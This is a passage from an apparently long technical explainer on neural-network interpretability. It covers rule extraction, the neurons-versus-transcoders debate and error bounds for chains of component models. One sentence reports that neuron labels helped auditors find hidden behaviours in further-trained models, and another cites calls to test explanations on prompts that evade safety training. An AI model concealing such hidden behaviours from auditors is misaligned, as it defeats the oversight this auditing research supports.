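Hemker and colleagues therefore also checked whether the rules depend on the same inputs as the network. They ranked the inputs by importance in the rules and compared this ranking with those from SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each input affected a prediction. CGXplain's rankings matched these better than ECLAIRE's did. Bonasera and Carrizosa call this kind of match *internal fidelity* and note that it is hard to assess (*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, 2024). SHAP and LIME are approximations, so the comparison is only indirect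 evidence.

### Complete rules, and the network's mistakes

Lal and Mithal tested NN2Rules on networks with two hidden layers of six and three units. The four datasets contained only categories or numbers grouped into three ranges. The complete rule lists matched the networks on every input, as the method guarantees. Lal and Mithal also made shorter lists by keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training example.

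| Dataset | Possible inputs | Complete list | Short list | Short list's fidelity | Its fidelity on the network's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 rules | 553 rules | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 rules | 134 rules | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 rules | 242 rules | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car acceptability | 1,728 | 182 rules | 163 rules | 94.5% | 53.8% |

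Nobody can take in 12,802 rules, though they describe only nine hidden units. The list is still useful for explaining single decisions, because someone can look up the rule that applied and ignore the rest. It is longer than necessary because NN2Rules always considers the features in a fixed order, which splits some natural rules into several.

The last column matters most because people tend to ask about mistakes. On the car data, the short list matched 94.5% of the network's decisions overall, but only about half of its wrong ones. A tree fitted to the network's outputs matched 95.1% overall, but only 38.5% of the wrong decisions. The network was 96.2% accurate on this dataset, so it made few mistakes and the percentages for them are rough. Still, the gap is unsurprising, because rules chosen to fit the training data mostly capture the regularities that make the network right, while its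 mistakes often come from unusual inputs.

### Rules for image networks

Rules that explain an image network need conditions more meaningful than the brightness of individual pixels. In *ERIC*, Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) based these conditions on the network's own filters, which respond to patterns in the image. They trained VGG16, a standard network with 13 convolutional (filter) layers, to distinguish three kinds of road scene at a time. ERIC treats a filter as "on" when its response is above its average, and uses decision trees to find rules that connect the filters to the answer.

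For desert roads, forest roads and streets, ERIC produced 25 rules that used 33 of the last layer's 512 filters. The rules classified 90.3% of test images correctly, compared with 94.7% for the network. Across all ten combinations of scenes, the best settings reduced accuracy by about ten percentage points on average.

To find out what a filter responds to, Townsend and colleagues looked at the ten images that activated it most. With labels such as "crowd" and "grass", one rule becomes "if there is a crowd and no grass, it is a street". This is a poor definition of a street, but it works when the only alternatives are desert and forest roads. It also explains why both the network and the rules misclassified a forest road with people and no grass as a street. Other filters were harder to name, and one got the label "TreesMisc".

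These rules start from the last filter layer, so they leave the earlier layers, which make up most of the network, unexplained. When Townsend and colleagues also extracted rules for earlier layers and linked them, accuracy fell and the program grew exponentially with each layer. ERIC therefore can't yet trace the coffee robot's answer "person found" all the way back to the camera image, although it could show which late filters led to that answer.

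### Controllers that act repeatedly

A controller, such as one that steers a robot, affects its own future inputs. If a tree imitating the controller makes one mistake, the robot may reach a position that never appeared in the tree's training data, where the tree is more likely to make another. Even if its errors were independent, a tree that matches the controller on 99% of steps would complete a 200-step run without a disagreement only 13% of the time.

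*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that extracts decision trees from controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and error to earn rewards. VIPER builds on an earlier algorithm, DAGGER. According to *MAVIPER* (2022), VIPER lets the current tree control the system, records the situations that arise, and looks up what the original controller would have done in each. It adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new tree, and repeats. At the end, it keeps the best tree.

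This trains the tree to recover from its own errors. VIPER also uses the network's estimates of the future reward from each action to focus the tree's training on situations where a wrong choice would lose a lot of reward. For a robot in an open room, turning left or right around a chair may make no difference, but at the top of the stairs the direction matters a great deal.

VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAGGER's, but *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that they don't achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. *MoËT* (2019) found that VIPER's trees stop improving beyond a certain depth, and did better on some tasks by combining several trees.

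*MoËT* also measured reward and fidelity separately. A tree can earn as much reward as the network while choosing different actions, which makes it a good controller but a poor explanation of the network. Engineers can then run the tree instead, and it would be an exact account of its own decisions. Running the tree also fits VIPER's original purpose of producing controllers whose safety is easier to verify.

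### Language models

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from language models with 0.8 billion parameters, each trained further for one task, such as detecting spam, toxicity or sarcasm. It translates a model's internal states into words from the model's vocabulary and treats each word as a yes-or-no variable. It then fits a rule that predicts the model's answer from a few of these variables. For example, on the sentence "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variables "bad" and "worse" outweighed "amazing", which came from the word "soooo".

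Across six tasks with two possible answers, one variable matched 76.7% of the models' decisions on average, and 16 variables matched 88.8%. With 16, agreement ranged from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam text messages. Rules based on the words in the text did much worse. The variables also had some connection to what the models responded to, since deleting the words behind the most influential variable shifted the model's answer in the predicted direction more often than deleting random words did.

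As with the small networks, the rules matched the models' answers less often when those answers were wrong. Gao and colleagues found 281 test examples that the models got wrong, and the rules matched the model's answer on only 66.2% of them.

In another of their experiments, fidelity improved while the explanation got worse. They kept the rules but had a small separate model predict the 16 variables directly from the text. Average fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%, although the small model predicted all 16 correctly on fewer than one in five texts. When they also trained the small model to match the original model's answers, fidelity rose to 93.3%, but its predictions of the variables became less accurate.

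*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) extracts rules from language models that judge whether text is harmful. The rules have the form "if this concept is present, despite these others". Their fidelity to one judge ranged from 71% to 98% across five datasets.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) instead looks for rules that describe attention layers, which let a language model combine information from different words. Relatively simple rules approximated some of the recognisable patterns inside these layers reasonably well, but other patterns were hard to describe briefly. Such rules come closer to modelling each component than a rule for the final answer does, but this work is an early step.

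### How hard exact extraction is

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studied how hard it is to check whether a rule is true of a network on all possible inputs. A single input that breaks a rule is enough to disprove it, but proving that no such input exists is harder. Wurm showed that the problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, including for *m*-of-*n* rules, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network and the rule.

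His proof turns a logical formula into a network whose output reaches 1 only if some combination of true and false values satisfies the formula. The rule "the output always stays below 1" holds exactly when no such combination exists. A fast way to check any rule would therefore give a fast way to solve a famously hard problem in logic.

Each ReLU is either on or off, and once we know which are on, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The nine hidden units in Lal and Mithal's networks have up to 512 on-off patterns, and a hundred units would have up to about 10³⁰. Many of these patterns may be impossible in a particular network, so real cases can be much easier than the worst case.

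Finding short rules is also hard. Gao and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of variables that gives a required fidelity is NP-hard, so they used a quick ranking instead. Even a model made of rules can be difficult to explain. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) found that some models designed to be interpretable can require exponential time to explain. Lists and sets of rules differ greatly from decision trees in how hard they are to explain, even though they look simpler.

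Researchers can avoid part of the problem by designing networks for rule extraction. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) uses units based on a logic with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. When every unit meets certain conditions, the network is a logical formula that a program can extract exactly. Otherwise, the extracted formula is an approximation with a measurable error.

*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) proved that a formula extracted from a network correctly decides whether one point in a graph can be reached from another in at most six steps. The network combined two circuits it had learned earlier, one for at most two steps and one for at most four. The proof covers every finite graph of the permitted kind, assuming exact arithmetic. Training produced a usable circuit in 74 of 100 attempts on the main tasks.

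### Choosing a method

A small decision tree or rule list is worth trying before extracting rules from a network. If it does the component's job well enough, engineers can use it instead of the network and won't have to check how closely extracted rules match the network's behavior.

If the network can't be replaced, exact extraction makes sense for a small network with a few categorical inputs. One example is a module that decides whether the coffee robot should recharge, based on ranges of battery level, distance and time of day. The complete list of rules may be long, but it contains the right rule for every decision.

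For larger networks with meaningful inputs, a pedagogical method is a good place to start. It is fast, and it is the only option when a supplier won't reveal the network's internals. On MAGIC, fitting a tree to the outputs took about 3 seconds, while ECLAIRE took 58. Using the hidden layers is worth the extra effort when the pedagogical rules aren't faithful enough to the network. Hemker and colleagues found that hidden layers helped most on difficult tasks, where the network was less accurate.

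When the inputs are pixels or text, the rules' conditions usually have to come from inside the network, as in ERIC and J-Miner. Engineers should then expect approximate rules and test them separately on mistakes and unusual inputs.

Engineers can also run the rules alongside the network. Whenever the two disagree, the system can report that it has no reliable explanation and save the input for an engineer to examine.

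## Choosing the parts of a large neural network

To explain a large neural network part by part, researchers must first decide what its parts are, since nobody designed its layers and neurons for particular tasks. For several years many researchers thought neurons were poor components, so they trained extra networks to find better ones, called *features*. A feature is a direction or unit inside a network that responds to one recognisable thing. In late 2026, several groups argued that neurons are much easier to understand than the field had assumed.

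### Layers and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, which each layer reads and adds to in turn. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain the neurons and work on each token separately.

A whole layer is too big to describe. One MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 10,240 neurons.

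A single neuron is much simpler. In most current models, it computes two weighted sums, *g* and *u*, of the numbers in the residual stream. It passes *g* through a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, then multiplies the result by *u* to get its activation. With *g* = 4 and *u* = 3, the activation is about 12. With *g* = 4 and *u* = −3, it is about −12, and with *g* = −4 and *u* = 3, it is only about −0.2. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Positive and negative activations change the residual stream in opposite directions, so researchers often count them as two units, the neuron's *poles*.

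A neuron therefore has clear inputs and outputs. The doubt was whether anyone could say in a few words when it activates.

### Superposition

*Polysemanticity* means that a neuron activates for several unrelated concepts, and Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) call it a key barrier to interpreting language models. The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Nick Cammarata, who helped find some of the early evidence, recounts it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). When Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model for interpretability in 2023, on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron got 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about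 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with a combination of neurons. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so pairs can represent no more concepts than single neurons could, but four neurons form six pairs and 100 form 4,950.

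This saving can cause ambiguity. Suppose we add a fourth neuron, and let neurons 1 and 4 together represent "river", 2 and 4 "Tuesday", and 3 and 4 "piano". A text about a cat on a piano activates all four neurons. So does a text about a chair that arrives on Tuesday, so the network can't distinguish the two. Such clashes do little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. Consistent with this, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that superposition can arise during training when the useful features are sparse in the training data, meaning that most of them are absent from any given text.

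In a network like this, neuron 1 has no single meaning, so its label would have to be "cat, chair or river". A reader couldn't tell from that label which of the three the network had recognised.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If concepts are hidden in combinations of neurons, researchers can try to recover the combinations. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as the sum of a few features. It works as follows:

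1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations in one place, such as an MLP layer.
2. For each of many thousands of candidate features, compute a weighted sum of the activations. Keep the few largest sums and set the rest to zero. This half is the encoder.
3. Multiply each remaining value by a fixed vector belonging to that feature, and add up the results. This half is the decoder.
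4. Compare the total with the original activations, and adjust the weights and vectors to reduce the difference.
5. After training, read the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and label it.

In the four-neuron example, the "cat" feature could add the values of neurons 1 and 2 and subtract 1. When only "cat" is present, the result is 1. The same formula gives 0 or less for the other five pairs, and negative results count as 0, so the decoder restores the original activations exactly. When a cat and a piano appear together, all six features equal 1, and the autoencoder fails for the same reason as the network.

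A *transcoder* also has an encoder and a decoder, but it uses them to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It imitates what the layer does, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes what the layer's activations contain. The encoder determines when each feature activates, and the decoder determines the feature's effect. This makes a transcoder a component model of the layer, and researchers can run the network with transcoders in place of its MLP layers.

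Neither tool is guaranteed to find the parts that the network itself uses. Training rewards a close match with few active features, and many different sets of features might provide one. A transcoder can therefore have good behavioural faithfulness but poor explanatory faithfulness, like the wrong XOR procedure.

### The case for reading neurons directly

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the original evidence. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he found that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share.

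Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. In the original network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. When he added newer architectural improvements but kept the network's size and training data the same, 99–100% of them were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. According to him, neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If neurons combined unrelated things because there were too few of them, the smallest versions should instead have done this most.

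Cammarata estimates that in language models, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The estimates come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He warns that they depend on how strong an activation must be to count, and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines. He thinks such extra meanings gradually branch off from existing ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

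Someone else might count that neuron as having two jobs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues try to make this judgement less subjective by grouping a neuron's activations according to which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either one such group or one that mattered far more than the others. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

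They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied and tested what the descriptions could predict. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since for a neuron that responds to Colorado, the model only has to tell passages about Colorado from text about other things. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and used the description to simulate its strong activations token by token. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

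Another way to determine what a neuron means is to look at what it adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when it activates for either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from these activations alone, and an existing automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them.

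### Neurons in disguise

If neurons are good components, training a dictionary might simply recover them. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, using 13 publicly available transcoders trained on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They compared every transcoder feature with every neuron in the same layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They called a feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder both had a similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 to the same neuron.

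Neuron features were a minority of the features in the dictionaries but accounted for a large share of the activations. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma model, they made up 5.9% of the features and 57.9% of the activations. In the largest model, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%.

Some neuron features contribute to behaviour that other researchers had already explained. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching neuron features in transcoders for that model, and removing their contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

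The other features looked much less like parts of the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only their random starting values. They counted a feature as recurring if the second transcoder had a close match for it.

| Features in the dictionary | Recurring features | Neuron features among them | Share of all activations from recurring features |
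|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 (74%) | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) | 13.7% |

In the largest dictionary, only about one feature in 45 recurred in a second training run. Features that did not recur accounted for more than 86% of the activations, so two transcoders might give an engineer quite different explanations of the same action. The layer's 10,240 neurons don't have this problem, because they are part of the network and stay the same each time someone studies it.

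Shabalin and Piotrowski's table gives some reason to doubt their suggestion that neuron features may be the only consistent structure that transcoders learn from the layer. The number of recurring features that are not neuron features increases from 2,200 in the smallest dictionary to 11,500 in the largest. They also report a substantial number of such features in transcoders trained with another method, but did not investigate them further.

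A separate test compared how the outputs of the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored only about 0.3. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, and the remaining features together scored about 0.05.

The features also depended on where training started. With a random start, 11% of the encoder's features ended up fairly close to a neuron (similarity above 0.5). When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the features at the neurons' directions, 92% did, and training reached the same error faster. Matching the layer's output well therefore does little to determine which features the encoder learns.

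### Where neurons are hard to read

Transcoders are clearly better than neurons at very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 word pairs and looked for the neuron and the transcoder feature that best indicated each one. The passage that activated each unit most strongly contained the right pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. The neurons did almost as well at separating text with the pair from text without it, with an average score of 0.988 out of 1, but they were responding to something that tends to accompany the pair.

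Transcoders can also separate meanings that neurons combine. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in one layer, none of which is specific to "red". Among the transcoder features that combined two to four neurons, one was for "red". This is one small case study, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features.

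Weak activations are harder to interpret than strong ones. In an automated test of how well texts that activate a unit can be distinguished from other texts, neurons did as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations but worse across the full range. Early layers may also be a problem, since neuron features are rare there, possibly because the neurons are more polysemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend considering transcoders for those layers.

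Explaining a network would be easier if weak activations didn't matter. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in their model to zero, and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. That figure is an average, so the predictions for a few tokens could still have changed completely.

Tigges and colleagues used a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. The 92.2% also leaves out the neurons in the model's shared expert, which is always active and which they left untouched. inneratom-ai (2026) reports in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, that the model has to keep 12% of all its active neurons to stay within the same 2.9%.

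The reply also covers 22 other open models. Larger models needed more neurons, but these made up a smaller share of the model's total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

The type of model may affect how polysemantic its neurons look. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary models. One explanation is that each neuron receives only tokens that the router has already sorted. inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with a standard clustering method in two mixture-of-experts models and found that the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

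Legibility also depends on the texts that researchers use to judge it. A neuron that responds to Colorado in ordinary web text might do something else in text unlike the sample. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on gibberish, on new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, on the instructions developers give their models, and on prompts designed to get around safety training. It also proposes, sensibly, that an explanation should at least tell us more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt would.

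For now, neurons seem to be the better first choice in late layers and for strong activations, since they are part of the network and need no extra training. Transcoders are worth training for narrow concepts if researchers train at least two and rely mainly on the features that recur across them. Cammarata's 90% is a proponent's rough estimate, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

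### What a label leaves out

Labels for neurons are already useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add. These neurons generally beat keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further. Large catalogues are also becoming available. In November 2026 Neuronpedia, the interpretability website that publishes *The Residual Stream* (2026), announced a release covering 8.6 million neurons in nine models.

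A complete catalogue would still be far from explaining what the model does. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, responding to Cammarata's essay, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. This need not contradict an estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, because someone can know what each of the 28 addition neurons responds to and still not know how together they add 36 and 59 to get 95.

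Labels for neurons also don't cover the attention layers, so they can't explain how a name at the start of a paragraph affects a word at the end. If the largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token, and 3% of them are not understood, as in Cammarata's estimate for a different model, then about 8,600 of the neurons used for each token have no explanation. A person also couldn't read and combine the labels for the other 277,000.

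Smaller sets may be enough for particular tasks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons can control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. Facts seem to be spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of these neurons represented something related to that fact.

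Cammarata himself says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests one reason why combining neurons could be difficult even if each is easy to read. She expects little superposition in the neurons, because the interference would cause too much noise. But she expects something like it in the residual stream, through which neurons in different layers communicate, because there is more need for compression there. A neuron that adds "John" would then add it to a list of numbers in which many other concepts overlap, and a later neuron that responds to "John" might also pick up some of those concepts.

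## Joining the component models and calculating the error

After modeling every component, engineers still have to describe how the components combine, connect the models accordingly, and calculate how much error the whole chain can contain. Even if ten component models are each right 98% of the time, the chain they form can be wrong one time in five. Some machines also do things that no model of a single component would predict.

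### Explaining how the parts combine

Under the criterion that Merry and colleagues propose, an explanation consists of two kinds of annotation. A *leaf annotation* makes a claim about what one part of a model does and gives evidence for it. A *composition annotation* does the same for a junction where the outputs of several parts meet. A full explanation arranges both kinds in a tree that leads from the individual parts to the whole model. In the earlier example of a medical model that uses age and blood pressure, the composition annotation would state how the two risk factors combine.

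PREDICT, the heart disease model used in New Zealand, multiplies most of its factors, but age also changes the effects of blood pressure and diabetes. For a woman of average age (56), each additional 10 mmHg of systolic blood pressure raises the risk by about 15%. The same increase raises it by only about 8% at age 70, according to the model's published coefficients. Diabetes roughly doubles a woman's risk at 40 and raises it by about 43% at 70. Merry and colleagues put these corrections into the annotations for blood pressure and diabetes, so a reader needs to know the patient's age to apply either annotation.

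Composition annotations can also be very simple. For a decision tree, the annotation only needs to explain that exactly one path applies to any input and that the end of this path gives the answer.

### Faithful parts and a faithful whole

Gauderis and colleagues define *compositional faithfulness* as a condition on every component. Someone who has only the explanation must be able to reconstruct each component closely enough that the reconstruction behaves like the original, up to a chosen tolerance. In simplified notation:

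*d*(*f*, *f′*) ≤ *ε* for every component *f*

Here *f′* is the component reconstructed from the explanation, *d* measures how much its behavior differs from the original component's, and *ε* is the tolerance. The explainer chooses *d* and the inputs on which to evaluate it.

If the tolerance is zero on all inputs and the models are connected as in the real system, the chain reproduces the system exactly. The first model outputs the correct signal, so the second receives the correct input, and so on through the chain.

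This argument fails with any larger tolerance. Suppose a model of the coffee robot's position sensor is never off by more than 1 cm, and the docking component starts charging when the robot is within 5 cm of the charger. If the robot stops at 5.5 cm and the sensor model gives 4.9 cm, the chain wrongly predicts that the robot will charge, even though the sensor model is within its tolerance and the docking model is perfect.

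Engineers can face a similar problem when they simplify a system one part at a time. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) describe a model of a room with two air conditioners, each with settings from 1 to 100. They first remove the second air conditioner's influence on the temperature, then the first one's. With both set to 100, they measure the error using the KL divergence, a common measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The first simplification has an error of 0.22 and the second 0.39, but the error between the original and the final model is 1.52, which is more than the sum of the two, 0.61.

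The original model gives a 39% chance that the temperature is above its lowest value. Rischel and Weichwald report 0.01% for the final model, but their formulas give about 1%, which is still far too low. The second step appears to add little error because they compare its result with a model that already makes higher temperatures too rare. They prove that two steps can each have a tiny error while their combined error is arbitrarily large.

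They also propose an error measure for which the total error is never more than the sum of the errors of the steps. By this measure, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the total error is 0.37, which is less than their sum of 0.42. Engineers who use a measure without this property should compare each new version of the chain with the original system, not only with the previous version.

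Another option is to require only that the whole chain match the original system. According to Gauderis and colleagues, this allows simpler explanations, because the new parts can follow patterns that cross the boundaries between the system's components. A transcoder that imitates one layer at a time can't capture such patterns. But a part of the explanation may then not correspond to any part of the system, so an engineer can't easily use it to locate a fault.

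### Measuring an explanation's length

A stricter tolerance usually requires a longer explanation. Gauderis and colleagues measure length by the *description length*, which is the number of bits needed to write down the components and the connections between them. Their example is a small classifier that takes 64 input features and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each component or connection.

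| Description of the classifier | Components and connections | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block that does everything | 3 | 256 | 48 + 2,048 = 2,096 |
| Three blocks, where the colour block also reads a signal meant for the animal block | 10 | 208 | 160 + 1,664 = 1,824 |
| Three blocks, where the colour block reads only its own inputs | 9 | 200 | 144 + 1,600 = 1,744 |

Splitting the single block adds 112 bits for components and connections but removes 384 bits of weights. Removing the unnecessary connection saves another 80 bits, and a reader can then understand how the classifier recognises colours without studying how it recognises animals. Splitting can also go too far, because nobody could follow the connections between a thousand tiny components, even if each one is trivial.

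Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the bit counts depend on arbitrary choices. The counts also don't measure how hard an explanation is for a person to understand. A short formula can be harder to understand than a page of simple rules. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a second measure, of how hard it is to relate the parts to human concepts. It depends on the reader, and they don't calculate it.

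### Components that are either right or wrong

Suppose a chain has ten component models, and each matches its component's output on 98% of the inputs that the component receives in the real system. The chain can be wrong only on runs where at least one model would give the wrong output for its component's real input, because otherwise each model passes the correct signal to the next.

Each of the ten models is wrong on 2% of runs. In the worst case, no two are wrong on the same run, and the errors affect 10 × 2% = 20% of runs. The chain therefore matches the system on at least 80% of runs. This result holds whether or not the errors are related, but it assumes that each component acts once per run, that "right" means an exact match, that the chain includes every signal that matters, and that future runs resemble the tested ones.

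If the errors are independent, all ten models are right on 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of runs. The chain's fidelity is also 82% if no error cancels another or disappears on the way to the output. It could be higher if the models tend to fail on the same runs. If all ten fail on the same 2%, the chain is right on the other 98%.

To guarantee 99% fidelity for the chain, the ten error rates must add up to no more than 1%, or 0.1% each if engineers divide the total equally. They can instead allow more error in a component that is hard to model and less in the others.

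Even an error rate of 0.1% per action is high for a machine that acts repeatedly. If ten components each act 100 times, a run contains 1,000 actions. If errors are independent, only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of runs contain no error. There is no useful guarantee without assuming independence, because the upper bound on the share of runs with an error is then 1,000 × 0.1% = 100%.

The errors are probably not independent. If the model of the person detector is wrong in a dark corridor, it will probably be wrong on many consecutive steps. Errors would then be concentrated in fewer runs, and more than 37% of runs would have none. A run with an error may also end correctly, because a slightly wrong wheel speed in the hallway may not stop the coffee from arriving. The 37% is therefore an estimate of how often the chain explains every step correctly, and the chain may predict the final action correctly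 more often than that.

### Errors in continuous signals

When components exchange quantities such as positions or pressures, a model is rarely exactly right, so what matters is how the size of the error changes along the chain. Suppose that each component model, given its true input, is off by at most *e*. Suppose also that when its input changes by some amount, its output changes by at most *L* times that amount. This *L* is called the Lipschitz constant. If *E*ₖ is the error after stage *k*, then:

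*E*ₖ ≤ *L* × *E*ₖ₋₁ + *e*

The first term is the error that arrives from the previous stage, enlarged or reduced by the current one. The second is the current model's own error. Starting from a correct input, the error after *k* stages is at most *e*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ᵏ⁻¹). With *e* = 0.01, this gives:

| Stages | *L* = 0.9 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
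| 2 | 0.019 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 66.5 |

With *L* = 0.9, the total error never exceeds 0.1, however long the chain is. With *L* = 1.5, errors of 0.01 at each of ten stages can add up to a total error of more than 1. Most of this total comes from the early stages. An error of 0.01 at the first stage can grow to 0.38 by the tenth, while the tenth stage's own error adds only 0.01. When the stages amplify errors, it is therefore most important to model the early stages accurately.

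Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound of this form for programs that predict the future by repeatedly applying a learned model of their surroundings. Their theorem also covers random outcomes, and it lets *L* be the smaller of the model's value and the real system's. But it assumes that the model is accurate to within *e* in every possible state. If engineers have tested a component model only on its true inputs, they have to use the model's own *L*. This value is often easy to find because component models are simple by design. For example, the *L* of a straight-line formula is its slope.

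The bound is a worst case. Asadi and colleagues show that a chain can reach it when every stage is linear and nothing is random. Usually some errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. The components may also have different values of *L*, and the table overstates the error if it uses the largest. For example, a pressure regulator with a strong diaphragm passes on only about a tenth of any change in the supply pressure, so its *L* is about 0.1 and it removes most of any earlier error.

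The bound often doesn't apply to rules and decision trees, because their outputs can jump when an input crosses a threshold, as in the docking example, and no finite *L* covers such a jump. A large neural network often has a finite *L*, but it can be too large to give a useful bound, and researchers usually measure the accumulated error directly.

### When good component models are not enough

A component model has to copy its component's mistakes. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that captions photographs. A detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model turns the words into 500 possible captions without access to the picture, and a ranker picks the best one. In one case, the detector wrongly listed a computer for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When people corrected the list, the caption got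 worse. The language model rated a bear with glasses as unlikely, and the new caption included a person who wasn't there.

Across 1,000 photographs, correcting the detector's list of objects raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 69.1%. Correcting its list of activities lowered the share to 57.1%. That drop is small enough to be chance, but Nushi and colleagues found individual captions that got worse for the same reason as the teddy bear's. An engineer who models the detector as listing what is in the picture would describe a better detector than the real one, and the chain would predict captions that the system doesn't produce.

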